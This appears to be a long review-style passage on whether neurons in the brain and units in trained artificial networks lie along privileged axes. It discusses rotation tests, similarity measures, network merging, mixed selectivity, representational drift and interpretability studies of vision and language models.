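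Even a well-mapped region can be hard to label. In *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues (2025) scanned people as they looked at body parts and objects. In part of the left visual cortex, responses to bodies, hands, tools and other objects people can manipulate overlapped along a continuous gradient. If the researchers had compared only tools with other objects, they might have labelled part of this gradient a tool area. By also varying how closely the pictured things were related to action, they found that action was a key organising factor there.

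## How can one test whether the individual units matter?

If a layer's units are just one of many equally good sets of axes, randomly rotating its activity should give artificial units that are as selective as the real ones and match another network's units just as well. Investigators can test this, but not with the usual measures for comparing networks, which analyse the geometry of a population and disregard the tuning of its neurons (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*).

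### What each measure ignores

Suppose two networks receive the same inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold their activities, with one row per input and one column per unit, so that each column is a tuning curve. We subtract each unit's mean and scale each matrix so that its squared entries sum to 1.

Linear regression predicts $Y$ from weighted sums of the units in $X$, using the weights $B$ that minimise $\|Y - XB\|^2$. Replacing $X$ with $XQ$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix, doesn't change the score, because the weights $Q^{-1}B$ give the same predictions. With a penalty on squared weights, only rotations are sure to preserve the score, because they don't change the penalty. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums in the same way, each uncorrelated with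 the earlier ones.

Similarity-matrix analysis correlates the entries of the two networks' similarity matrices. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead takes the dot product of the two matrices and divides it by their sizes:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|X^TY\|^2}{\|X^TX\|\,\|Y^TY\|}.$$

Procrustes distance is the difference that remains after rotating one network's activity to fit the other's as closely as possible, $\min_Q\|X - YQ\|$. One-to-one matching uses the same formula but allows $Q$ only to reorder the units.

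| Measure | Changes that don't affect the score | What a perfect score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without a penalty | Any invertible map of the predicting network | One network's activity is a linear function of the other's |
| CCA | Any invertible map of either network | Each network's activity is a linear function of the other's |
| Similarity matrices, CKA, Procrustes | Rotation | The two populations have the same geometry |
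| One-to-one matching | Reordering | The two networks have the same tuning curves |

For example, suppose one network has a size unit and a brightness unit whose activities $s$ and $b$ are uncorrelated and equally variable. The second network's units are $(s-b)/\sqrt2$ and $(s+b)/\sqrt2$, the 45-degree rotation from the spot network. Regression and CCA give perfect scores, CKA is 1 and the Procrustes distance is 0. But neither original unit correlates with a rotated unit more strongly than $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. If the second network instead kept the original units but doubled the size unit's activity, regression would still give a perfect score, but CKA would fall to 0.86.

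A correlation of 0.71 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If two uncorrelated, equally variable units are randomly rotated and matched to the originals, the absolute correlation is 0.90 on average, with a minimum of 0.71. In a layer of 768 such units, a random direction has an absolute correlation of only about 0.12 with its best-matching unit.

### Matching unit to unit

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt to match units across networks. They trained four image classifiers of the same design from different random weights and correlated the units of one with those in the same layer of another. Their *semi-matching* method pairs each unit with its most correlated counterpart, even if several units share that counterpart. The correlations between paired units ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3, so some units recurred almost exactly and others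 had no close equivalent.

Li and colleagues also tried one-to-one matching, which gave most units the same partner as the first method had. Where the two methods disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated with the unit. They suggest that one network might use six units for faces where another uses five, which would leave one unit without a counterpart. But they did not compare the matches with those of randomly rotated units, so the weaker correlations are hard to interpret.

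One-to-one matching also requires layers of equal size. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, remove this restriction by letting a unit divide its match among several partners. Their correlation score is

$$s(X,Y) = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\text{corr}(x_i, y_j),$$

where $P_{ij} \geq 0$ is the share of the match that goes to units $i$ and $j$. Each of the $N_x$ units in the first network has a total share of $1/N_x$, and each of the $N_y$ units in the second has $1/N_y$. With equal numbers of units, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one matching. The *soft matching distance* minimises the average squared distance between tuning curves instead, and takes the square root. It is zero if both networks have the same tuning curves in the same proportions, so duplicating every unit has no effect.

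The fixed shares prevent a large network from matching everything. Suppose networks A and B have three units each, with no correlation between them, and network C contains copies of all six. Semi-matching gives a perfect score for A with C and for B with C, though A and B have nothing in common. In soft matching, only half of each A unit's share can go to its copy in C, so the score is 0.5.

Soft matching, a stricter measure than regression, can reveal differences between models that regression misses. Khosla and Williams compared four image-recognition networks with brain scans of people looking at 1,000 images. Regression gave similar rankings for three visual pathways and for different architectures. Under soft matching, the networks fit the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition, better than the other two, and convolutional networks fit it better than transformers. The brain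 units were voxels, small volumes of tissue that each contain many neurons, so this result does not directly concern the tuning of single neurons.

### The rotation test

The rotation test supplies the missing baseline:

1. Choose a score that depends on the axes, such as the match with another network's units, the correlation with a known variable, or a measure of how selective the units are.
2. Compute the score for the recorded units.
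3. Apply a random rotation to the recorded activity, with every rotation equally likely, and compute the score again. Repeat this with many rotations.
4. Compare the original score with the rotated ones.

If the recorded units score no better than the rotated ones, the test gives no evidence that the recorded units' axes are special. Khosla and Williams also apply partial rotations, $Q^\alpha$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full random rotation $Q$). A steady fall in the score as $\alpha$ increases is stronger evidence that the axes are special than a single comparison.

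de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, add an upper limit. They write a rotation as $e^S$, where $S^T = -S$, and adjust $S$ by gradient descent to find the rotation that gives the best match. This shows how close the original units come to the best possible axes. In their language models, the original axes did better than random ones but much worse than the best.

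De Varda and colleagues distinguish two possible findings. If units match those of another network, the axes recur, even if no one can say what they represent. If units match a labelled variable, such as the grammatical correctness of a sentence, the axes have interpretable content. Matching to labels depends on which labels are chosen, and it could miss units that encode the sum and difference of two labelled variables. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes special axes to the constraints of the task, which could make the axes recur even when they have no simple label.

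A related test, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), instead checks whether activity vectors cluster around the special axes. In an experiment like that of Godfrey and colleagues, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, 2023) rotated the sums entering a layer's nonlinearity rather than recorded activity. Retraining the later layers could not restore the original accuracy. This experiment tests whether the network can work with different axes, not whether its existing units are selective.

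### What can make ordinary units look special

Besides changing how units align with variables, rotation can make activities negative, which makes some selectivity indices meaningless. A common index divides the difference between two responses by their sum and should never exceed 1. It gives 0.5 for responses of 3 and 1, but 3 for responses of 2 and −1. Correlations avoid this problem because adding a constant to a unit's activity doesn't affect them.

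Measures of sparsity can make the original units appear special even if their activities are unrelated to the input. Suppose 100 units have independent, exponentially distributed activities, so that each is usually low and occasionally high. Their excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 6. After a random rotation it averages only about 0.18, because each new unit's activity is a weighted sum of many independent activities and so is nearly Gaussian. If an untrained network of the same design shows a similar gap between original and rotated units, that would suggest the gap comes from the nonlinearity rather than from learning.

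Noise that differs between neurons can also exaggerate the effect of rotation. If two units encode uncorrelated variables with variance 1, and the second unit also has noise with variance 3, their correlations with their own variables are 1 and 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, both units contain some of the noise, and each has a correlation of 0.45 with either variable. Dividing each correlation by the highest value possible given the unit's noise yields 1 for the original units and 0.71 for the rotated ones, the same as without noise. De Varda and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their comparison with brain scans by rotating only the language model, so the noise in each voxel stays the same.

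A unit with unusually high variance causes a different distortion. Suppose one unit has a variance of 100 and 99 others have a variance of 1, all uncorrelated. A typical rotated unit has a correlation of about 0.71 with the high-variance unit, so the rotated units resemble poor copies of it and match everything else less well. Giving all units the same variance before the rotation removes this effect. High variance also doesn't guarantee that a unit is important. *Representation Biases* reports that networks represent some features more strongly than others for reasons such as their simplicity or frequency in the data.

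A few extreme inputs can have a similar effect. De Varda and colleagues left out certain tokens at the start and end of sentences because their activity vectors were orders of magnitude longer than the rest and inflated the results. They also chose each unit's partner on one set of inputs and measured the correlation on another, since the best match among hundreds of candidates will correlate well partly by chance.

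### Does merging two networks show that their units match?

Averaging the weights of two networks, as Lim and colleagues did, is another way to test whether their units match. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most networks trained with stochastic gradient descent differ mainly in the order of their units. If so, the loss should not rise along the straight line between two networks' weights once the units of one are suitably reordered. The size of any rise is called the *loss barrier*.

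*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives practical ways to find the reordering. *Activation matching* pairs units with similar responses. *Weight matching* reorders units to make the two networks' weights as similar as possible, and needs no data. Solving this exactly is NP-hard for deeper networks because reordering one layer also changes the incoming weights of the next, but improving one layer at a time gives a good answer within seconds or minutes.

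With these methods, the barrier disappeared for digit classifiers and for very wide image classifiers, but not for narrow ones. The barrier fell by 67% for a network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The conjecture is almost impossible to refute by search, since even a small network with layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ possible orderings of its units.

Brown and colleagues conclude that wide networks merge more easily partly because they tolerate noise, with each network acting as noise for the other. When they measured the correlation between matched units directly, it hardly changed with width, even as the barrier fell. Averaging a trained network with a random one also did less damage at greater widths. This weakens the earlier evidence that wide networks learn the same units in different orders.

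Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, then merged very wide networks without any reordering. For the image classifier VGG-11, averaging reduced accuracy by 1.3 percentage points without weight matching and 7.0 with it. For ResNet-20, the losses were 2.7 and 5.1 points. Shuffling the units at random before averaging did little harm. (The loss barrier nearly disappeared too, once they rescaled the merged network's outputs.)

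Their explanation is that the two networks can operate side by side in the merged one. Suppose the averaged hidden layer has activity $\tfrac12(h_A + h_B)$, where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the original networks' activities. If each network's outgoing weights, $W_A$ or $W_B$, give zero when applied to the other's activity, the next layer receives

$$\tfrac12(W_A+W_B)\cdot\tfrac12(h_A+h_B) = \tfrac14(W_Ah_A + W_Bh_B).$$

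The merged network then behaves like a vote between the originals, and the units in one original don't have to resemble those in the other. Wide networks come closer to meeting this condition when their weight matrices have low rank. With weaker weight decay, the rank increased and merging failed.

*Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai, 2026) chose the order of the units to reduce interference instead of pairing similar units. This allowed narrower networks to merge. It also worked for two networks trained on different tasks, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, where weight matching struggled. Successful merging is therefore weak evidence that two networks have matching units. Correlations between the units are more direct evidence, if a rotation test supplies the baseline.

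### When the stimuli themselves are symmetric

Two networks can also look different because of a symmetry in their inputs. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example equivalent to the earlier tie between aligned and mixed ReLU units. Four ReLU units, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart, encode a direction on a circle. If all directions are equally common and equally important, the code works equally well after all four preferred directions are rotated by the same angle $\varphi$, whatever its size.

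As before, the similarity matrix changes. For angles up to 90 degrees, the similarity of the stimuli "right" and "up" is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. It is 0 at $\varphi = 0$, where each stimulus activates a different unit, and 0.5 at 45 degrees, where one unit responds to both.

Even when units are matched between two networks, the best correlation between their tuning curves is only 0.59 if one network's preferred directions are rotated by 45 degrees relative to the other's.

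The effect also appeared in learned codes. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 autoencoders on rotated copies of one handwritten character. The preferred angles varied from run to run but had no clear effect on reconstruction error. But the CKA between two networks fell steeply as the difference in their preferred angles grew, with a correlation of −0.91.

The effect shrinks as the number of units grows, if their tuning width stays the same. For $n$ units, when $n$ is a multiple of four, the similarity of two stimuli 90 degrees apart varies by at most $\frac{2}{n}\tan\frac{\pi}{n}$, which is 0.5 for four units and 0.025 for sixteen. Narrower tuning can restore the effect. Training can also restore it, because noisy gradient steps can align many units along the same four directions, and an L1 penalty on activity can silence all but four units.

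The differences are real, and they matter when asking whether the code is mixed or aligned. They also matter if the task treats some directions as special, because the networks are then no longer equivalent. But if the task respects the symmetry, a low similarity score doesn't show that two networks work differently. An investigator who knows the symmetry can shift one network's stimulus labels before comparing the two, and see whether the difference disappears.

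## Do neurons in the brain lie along special axes?

The most direct tests indicate that neurons in sensory cortex do lie along special axes. Khosla and colleagues ran the rotation test on several kinds of neural recordings and on convolutional networks trained on natural images or sounds. They matched units between individuals, between networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. In all three comparisons, the original axes matched better than randomly rotated ones.

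The match between individuals is especially informative, because it means that their brains share axes as well as geometry.

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that units selective for faces, places and food also appear in networks that are given no information about how much these categories matter to people. The categories' importance may therefore not be why these axes exist. The paper hypothesizes instead that special axes help a network perform its task under structural constraints such as nonlinear activation functions. Similarly, *Contravariance Theory* notes that edge-detecting units much like those in the primary visual cortex (V1) appear in the early layers of networks whose training rewards only the final output.

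Khosla and colleagues also report that with the axes found in brains and networks, fewer neurons need to be active, connections to downstream neurons need less wiring, and learning generalises better under biologically realistic constraints. These are good reasons for a brain to have such axes, but they don't show how the axes arose.

The effect is much weaker for language. In brain scans of nine people reading sentences, de Varda and colleagues predicted each of 273 voxels in the language network from the best-matching unit of a language model. Across 12 models, the average correlation was 0.065 in one experiment and 0.071 in another. Rotating the models' activity lowered it to 0.054 and 0.052. The correlation fell for every model in both experiments, but a correlation of 0.07 explains only about 0.5% of a voxel's variance. In sensory cortex, the original axes come much closer to the best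 that any rotation can achieve.

Voxels also complicate the interpretation, since similar cortical maps could give two people similar voxels even if the individual neurons inside each voxel mix variables.

Axes can also reveal differences that population measures miss. In *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) split the activity of each pathway in the human visual system into sparse components, and found that the components' response profiles differed clearly between pathways. Yet networks trained on a single task predict activity throughout the visual system surprisingly well, which on its own would suggest that the pathways work alike.

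### Does rotation make a visual code more expensive?

A neuron that reads from a population may have no use for special axes. Bordelon, Pehlevan and Serre (2022), in *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias*, modelled a readout neuron that learns from examples. After each error, it changes every incoming weight in proportion to the activity of that input. If the weights start at zero, they end up as a weighted sum of the activity vectors $r(\theta_\mu)$ for the training stimuli. The response to a new stimulus $\theta$ is then

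$$f(\theta) = \sum_\mu \alpha_\mu\, r(\theta_\mu)\cdot r(\theta),$$

where the numbers $\alpha_\mu$ depend on the training examples. The population's activity enters only through dot products, which rotation preserves. Bordelon and colleagues illustrated this with recordings of about 20,000 neurons in mouse V1. A readout trained on a randomly rotated version of the activity learned exactly the same responses as one trained on the original.

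The two versions may differ in energy use, however. To compare them, Bordelon and colleagues rotated the activity around the neurons' spontaneous firing rates, then shifted each rotated neuron's activity by the amount that kept it nonnegative with as few spikes as possible.

For example, suppose two neurons have no spontaneous activity and respond to four stimuli with the patterns (4, 0), (0, 4), (0, 0) and (0, 0), a total of 8 spikes. After a 45-degree rotation, one neuron responds with 2.83, 2.83, 0 and 0. The other would respond with 2.83, −2.83, 0 and 0, but firing rates can't be negative, so its responses must all shift up by 2.83. The total rises to about 17 spikes because the second neuron now fires even for the two stimuli that neither original neuron responded to.

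In mouse V1, the recorded code used much less activity than random rotations of it, for both gratings and natural images. This held for subsets of neurons of various sizes and for subsets of the stimuli. The recordings measured calcium signals, which track spikes indirectly, but electrode recordings of mouse visual cortex gave the same result. The real neurons were also more selective, each responding strongly to fewer stimuli than a rotated neuron did.

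Bordelon and colleagues then searched for the rotation that used the least activity, and found one that used even less than the real code. Both used far less than the random rotations. The V1 code therefore seems to keep activity low but not to minimize it, so other influences, such as wiring or the history of learning, may also shape it.

The test does not show that each V1 neuron responds to only one variable, because rotation spreads out any sparse activity. Neurons that fired rarely and at random would also appear to need less total activity than their rotated versions.

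### Neurons that follow a single direction

Studies of higher visual areas often report *axis coding*, in which a neuron responds more and more strongly as an image changes along one direction in a space of visual features. Axis coding doesn't mean that neurons lie along special axes. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* took its features from a pretrained image-recognition network and found axis coding in 47 recording channels in the left fusiform gyrus (41%), 38 in the right (44%), and 18 in the left inferior temporal gyrus (25%). Some of the directions were easy to interpret, such as the change from natural to artificial objects in one channel and animacy in another.

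*Distinct attentional characteristics of neurons with visual feature coding* reports axis coding in macaques' visual areas V4, TEO and TE but not in their orbitofrontal cortex.

Axis coding alone can't show that the directions are special, because rotation preserves it. If every neuron's activity is a weighted sum of features, so is every rotated neuron's. The evidence has to come from the directions themselves, which might recur across neurons and animals or correspond to variables that someone identified independently.

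Face-selective neurons are the best candidates for neurons that lie along special axes. According to *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Chang and Tsao found that these neurons encode a face's identity along about 50 shared axes. In 2021 Irina Higgins and colleagues compared neurons in a macaque face area with the hidden units of β-VAEs, autoencoders designed to separate variables. Single neurons often matched single hidden units, some of which stood for nameable properties such as age or gender. The neurons matched β-VAEs more closely than several other models, including ordinary image classifiers.

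This is stronger evidence than axis coding because nobody specified which variables the autoencoder should find. However, the comparison covers only faces, which vary in fewer ways than images in general. In V4, an intermediate visual area, *Dual-feature selectivity* found neurons whose preferred directions combine colour, texture, curvature and object structure in arbitrary ways. We don't yet know whether those directions are built from a small shared set.

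The choice of images can also make a neuron look simpler than it is. In the Harvard Gazette's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, Binxu Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" because it responds to a cat can be "a trap". Researchers who pick the images themselves may never show the neuron the patterns that drive it most. Wang and Carlos Ponce therefore used a generative model to create test images guided by the neurons' responses.

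### Why mixed neurons can be useful

The best-known evidence against specialised neurons comes from the prefrontal cortex. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from monkeys that remembered sequences of objects. Many neurons responded to combinations of the task's variables. When the researchers removed each neuron's selectivity for a variable, they could still decode that variable from the population.

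Rigotti and colleagues argued that this *mixed selectivity* makes a population more flexible. Let $a$ be 1 if a first object is present and 0 if it is absent, and let $b$ be the same for a second object. There are 16 ways to divide the four possible situations into "respond" and "don't respond". With one neuron for $a$ and one for $b$, a linear readout with a threshold can produce 14 of them. It can't produce the XOR task, in which the animal must respond when exactly one object is present, or the opposite of that task.

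Adding a neuron with activity $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, which fires only when both objects are present, makes all 16 possible. For example, the readout

$$a + b - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

is 1 when exactly one object is present and 0 otherwise. The extra neuron moves one of the four activity patterns out of the plane that contained them all. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*, make the general point that nonlinear mixing produces high-dimensional activity, which linear classifiers can use flexibly.

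Merely rotating the two original neurons has no such benefit. One neuron would represent the sum of $a$ and $b$ and the other their difference, but the four patterns would still lie in a plane, and the readout could still produce only 14 of the 16 divisions. The argument for mixed selectivity therefore supports having nonlinear combinations but doesn't imply that a brain's axes should be arbitrary.

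An energy limit can even favour such combinations. Suppose a linear readout must recover $a$, $b$ and their product $ab$, and that all four situations are equally common. A neuron with activity $a - ab$ fires only when the first object is present without the second, so its average squared activity is 0.25. Separate neurons for $a$ and $ab$ with weights of the same size use 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Mixing uses less energy because the three variables are not range independent, as $ab$ can't be 1 when $a$ is 0. A mixed neuron in a task that requires combinations is therefore not evidence against the theory that constraints determine tuning.

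Rigotti and colleagues also found that the activity had fewer dimensions when the monkeys made errors. This suggests that the animals used the combinations, though it doesn't show that losing them caused the errors.

Activity in the prefrontal cortex may be more orderly than it appears from individual neurons. In *The neuronal implementation of representational geometry in primate prefrontal cortex*, Lin, Nieder and Jacob recorded from monkeys that had to hold something in memory despite interference. They used sparse coding to divide the population's activity into components, and could trace each one to particular neurons. The components separated memories that ordinary population methods would describe only as a geometric structure.

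Neurons involved in navigation mix variables too. In 2017 Kiah Hardcastle and colleagues reported that many neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex combine position, heading and running speed in varied ways. (As discussed earlier, an unmeasured variable can make a pure neuron look mixed, but some of these combinations are probably real.)

*Multiple types of navigational information are independently encoded in the population activities* tested how information is distributed across neurons in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampal region, by deleting neurons from the data one at a time. Deleting the neurons most informative about position made position harder to decode much faster than random deletion did. Deleting those most informative about speed or direction affected position decoding about as much as random deletion. How informative a neuron is about speed therefore seems unrelated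 to how informative it is about position. If the population consisted of separate specialists, deleting the speed neurons first should have spared position.

### How many cortical neurons fall into categories?

A neuron can mix variables and still belong to a group whose members all mix them in the same way. Neuroscientists call a population *categorical* if its neurons form such groups. In 2019 Junya Hirokawa and colleagues reported a particularly clear case in the orbitofrontal cortex of rats, where each group's response profile matched one variable in a model of the rats' decisions, such as their confidence. The neurons that project to the striatum mostly carried a single variable, the value of the choice, so a neuron's function was related to its wiring.

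*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looked for groups on a much larger scale, using 13,733 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The mice saw a pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The paper estimated how strongly each neuron's activity depended on eight variables, including the side and contrast of the pattern, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and movements of the whiskers.

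They then clustered the neurons of each region by these eight numbers and measured how well separated the clusters were. Since a clustering program will find clusters in any data, they did the same with artificial neurons drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. Only a few regions, all of them primary sensory areas, had better separated clusters than the artificial data.

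Neurons do form groups when all cortical regions are analysed together. Posani and colleagues found that these groups reflect the large-scale organisation of the cortex. Regions with stronger anatomical connections also had more similar average selectivity, with a correlation of 0.45. Specialisation is therefore clearer between areas than among the neurons within most areas.

Posani and colleagues also measured how many ways of dividing the experimental conditions a linear readout could learn. The score was above 90% of its maximum in every region, including the categorical ones. This weakens the case that a brain must give up specialised groups of neurons to stay flexible, at least for a task with this many conditions.

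This task is a poor test of whether constraints align most cortical neurons with variables, because the outcome depends on the side and the choice together. We can code each of the three as −1 or 1, with the outcome equal to 1 if the choice is correct. Any two of them can then take every combination of values, but only four of the eight combinations of all three are possible.

Suppose those four are equally common. A neuron with activity

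$$\text{side} + \text{choice} + \text{outcome} + 1$$

has an activity of 4 in one of them and 0 in the other three, so its average squared activity is 4. Three pure neurons with weights of the same size each need a baseline of 1 and use 2, for a total of 6. The linear theory therefore predicts mixed neurons in any area that has to represent all three variables at once. Real mice are usually correct, and the three variables matter at different moments, so the size of the saving would differ.

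The result is also uncertain because the model explained only 16% of the variance in a typical neuron's activity and summarised each variable's influence over a whole trial as one number. Two groups of neurons that respond to the same variable at different times could therefore look alike. Still, the method can detect groups, since it found them in primary sensory areas. Posani and colleagues note that earlier studies found categories in the orbitofrontal cortex of rodents but not in the posterior parietal cortex. Differences between tasks may explain part of the disagreement.

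### What if a neuron's tuning changes?

Neurons can change their tuning over days or weeks while an animal's behaviour stays the same. This *representational drift* is a problem for the claim that constraints determine how each neuron responds, because if they did, tuning should stay the same as long as the task and the constraints do.

In 2013 Yaniv Ziv and colleagues tracked thousands of hippocampal neurons in mice that explored a familiar place over several weeks. The set of active place cells changed each day, and any two days' sets shared only about 15–25% of their cells. But the cells active on both days fired in the same places. In 2021 Carl Schoonover and colleagues found more drastic changes in the mouse piriform cortex, which processes smells. When a linear decoder was trained on the first day's responses to a set of odours, its accuracy was close to chance about a month later.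 Smelling the same odours every day slowed the drift.

These changes could be of several kinds, with different consequences for the theory.

| What happens to the code | The population's set of tuning curves | Similarity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons trade roles | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The activity rotates | Changes | Stays the same |
| The code moves between equally good nonlinear codes | Changes | Usually changes |

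If neurons only trade roles, energy and nonnegativity constraints can still determine which tuning curves the population contains, since they never determined which neuron has which curve. Ziv's results are closer to neurons trading roles than to a rotation, which would have moved or blurred the remaining place fields. But such large turnover suggests that location and cell type, which are supposed to break permutation symmetry, leave many neurons interchangeable.

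A free rotation would be much stronger evidence against special axes than an exchange of roles between neurons would be, because nonnegativity should prevent rotation unless the activity patterns lie well away from zero. One could test for rotation by comparing the tuning curves from different days with soft matching, which ignores the order of the neurons. If the neurons had only traded roles, the tuning curves would match perfectly, apart from noise.

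Drift between equally good nonlinear codes is harder to dismiss, because the constraints may permit it. For units that encode a direction on a circle, as in the earlier example, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that noisy training or an energy penalty can produce a sparse code that still drifts. An energy penalty can therefore make units selective without fixing which direction each one responds to.

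Noise in neurons' responses doesn't prevent this kind of drift either. Suppose the amount of noise depends on the stimulus only through the neuron's average response, as in a standard model of random spiking. Shifting all the preferred directions then shifts the noise with them, so the code remains equally good unless the task treats some directions as special.

Tuning can also change within a fraction of a second. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* (Shi, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that face-selective neurons in macaques first use a code suited to detecting faces, then switch together to one suited to telling individual faces apart. Averaging over the whole response would blend the two codes, so a neuron that follows one direction at each moment could look mixed. A label based on the neuron's early response would also be wrong for its later one.

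### Which theory fits which finding?

The table compares the main findings with three views: that the axes are arbitrary, that constraints determine them, and that neurons mix variables to keep the readout flexible.

| Finding | Arbitrary axes | Constraints | Flexible readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals share axes in sensory cortex | Contradicts it | Predicted | Not predicted |
| Mouse V1 uses less activity than its random rotations | Contradicts it | Predicted | Not predicted |
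| A cheaper rotation of V1 exists | No prediction | Predicted only if other costs matter too | No prediction |
| Some face and orbitofrontal neurons follow single variables | Contradicts it | Predicted if the variables are range independent | Not predicted |
| Most regions of mouse cortex lack distinct groups | Fits | Fits if the task's variables are not range independent | Predicted |
| Linear readouts are flexible in every region | No prediction | No prediction | Predicted |
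| Tuning drifts while behaviour is stable | Fits | Fits if neurons trade roles or several codes are equally good | No prediction |

The view that the axes are arbitrary is hardest to defend in sensory cortex, where every direct test has contradicted it. Outside sensory cortex, the other two views are difficult to tell apart because they often predict the same kinds of neurons. The evidence also supports the constraint theory less than it appears to, because the theory can accommodate both pure and mixed neurons, depending on the range of the variables, and most of these experiments were not designed to control that range.

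Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers describe neurons. *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code* (2026), by Khosla, Benna and colleagues, a group that includes researchers known for work on both specialised and mixed neurons, argues that many apparent contradictions come from inconsistent definitions and from the choice of variables used to describe the responses. The neuron in the mouse example above mixes side, choice and outcome, but it responds to just one of the four situations that can occur, so it looks specialised when described in terms of those situations.

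## Do the units of trained artificial networks lie along special axes?

In many vision networks, individual units are easier to interpret than random directions, though an influential early study found no difference. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the held-out images that most activated a given hidden unit. They then did the same for random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all the units' activities. In a digit classifier, the top images for one unit shared a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. AlexNet, an early classifier of photographs, gave similar results. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space of activity as a whole carries the meaning more than individual units do.

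However, the test used by Szegedy and colleagues could not distinguish a pure unit from a mixed one. Suppose each of ten units is active for one digit and inactive for the other nine. A random direction responds to all ten digits to different degrees, but its strongest responses are all to the digit with the largest weight. Its top images therefore look as uniform as those of a pure unit. Only the weaker responses would reveal the mixture, and the comparison left them out. They also judged the images by eye.

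### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a score instead. They collected images in which people had labelled the pixels that belong to each of 1,197 concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For each unit, they marked the 0.5% of image locations where it was most active across the whole collection. They then compared the marked area with each concept's area:

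$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both}}{\text{area in either}}.$$

A unit counts as a detector for its best concept if this score exceeds 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. If the unit and the concept each cover 0.5% of the pixels, they need to share only about 8% of their areas, though this is still about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. Unlike inspecting the top images, using this score penalises a unit for missing a concept as well as for responding to other things.

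Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, in a version trained to recognise places. The number of different concepts detected by at least one unit fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops, which grew with the angle. Accuracy was unaffected, because the next layer could undo the rotation. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in the number of detected concepts in both of the networks it tested.

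Training with *batch normalisation*, which standardises each unit's activity over a batch of images, greatly reduced the number of detectors but left accuracy about the same (50.5%, compared with 50.0% without it). Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the axes rotate more easily during training, but they didn't test this. Batch normalisation also standardises each unit separately, so it does not treat all directions alike.

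Later results are less uniform. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the dissection on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and inside the residual blocks of ResNet-50. The percentage of units that counted as detectors tended to rise as they rotated the activity. This is an exception, but the percentage doesn't measure how many different concepts the units detect. Rotation could raise it by spreading one strongly represented concept, such as sky, over many units.

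Deliberately chosen directions may also make better axes than units do. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) grouped the images that most activated a neuron into clusters and found a direction for each cluster. The images' activity vectors were much closer to these directions than to the neuron's own axis. Some of this advantage is automatic, since the method fitted the directions to the images. Still, de Varda and colleagues found similar evidence when they searched for the best rotation of a language model.

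### Outliers in the residual stream

A transformer's residual stream, unlike its MLP units, has no elementwise nonlinearity to single out the coordinate axes. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) therefore argues that there is little reason to expect the stream's features to align with those axes.

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model. A typical layer had 20 to 60 of these outlier coordinates out of 1,280. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should have been spread over all the coordinates, with about $1/\sqrt{1280}$, or 3%, of its size in each.

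They measured the effect by calculating the *kurtosis* of the coordinates of one token's vector, which is the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. A single outlier can raise this a lot. If 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1 and the last one is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. The trained model's kurtosis was far above 3, and a random rotation of the same activity lowered it to almost exactly 3. The measure can miss special axes, though, because features with Gaussian activity would also give a value of 3.

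Elhage and colleagues first suspected that the outliers came from LayerNorm, which is not fully symmetric under rotation. They replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The model performed just as well, but the outliers were as large as before or slightly larger.

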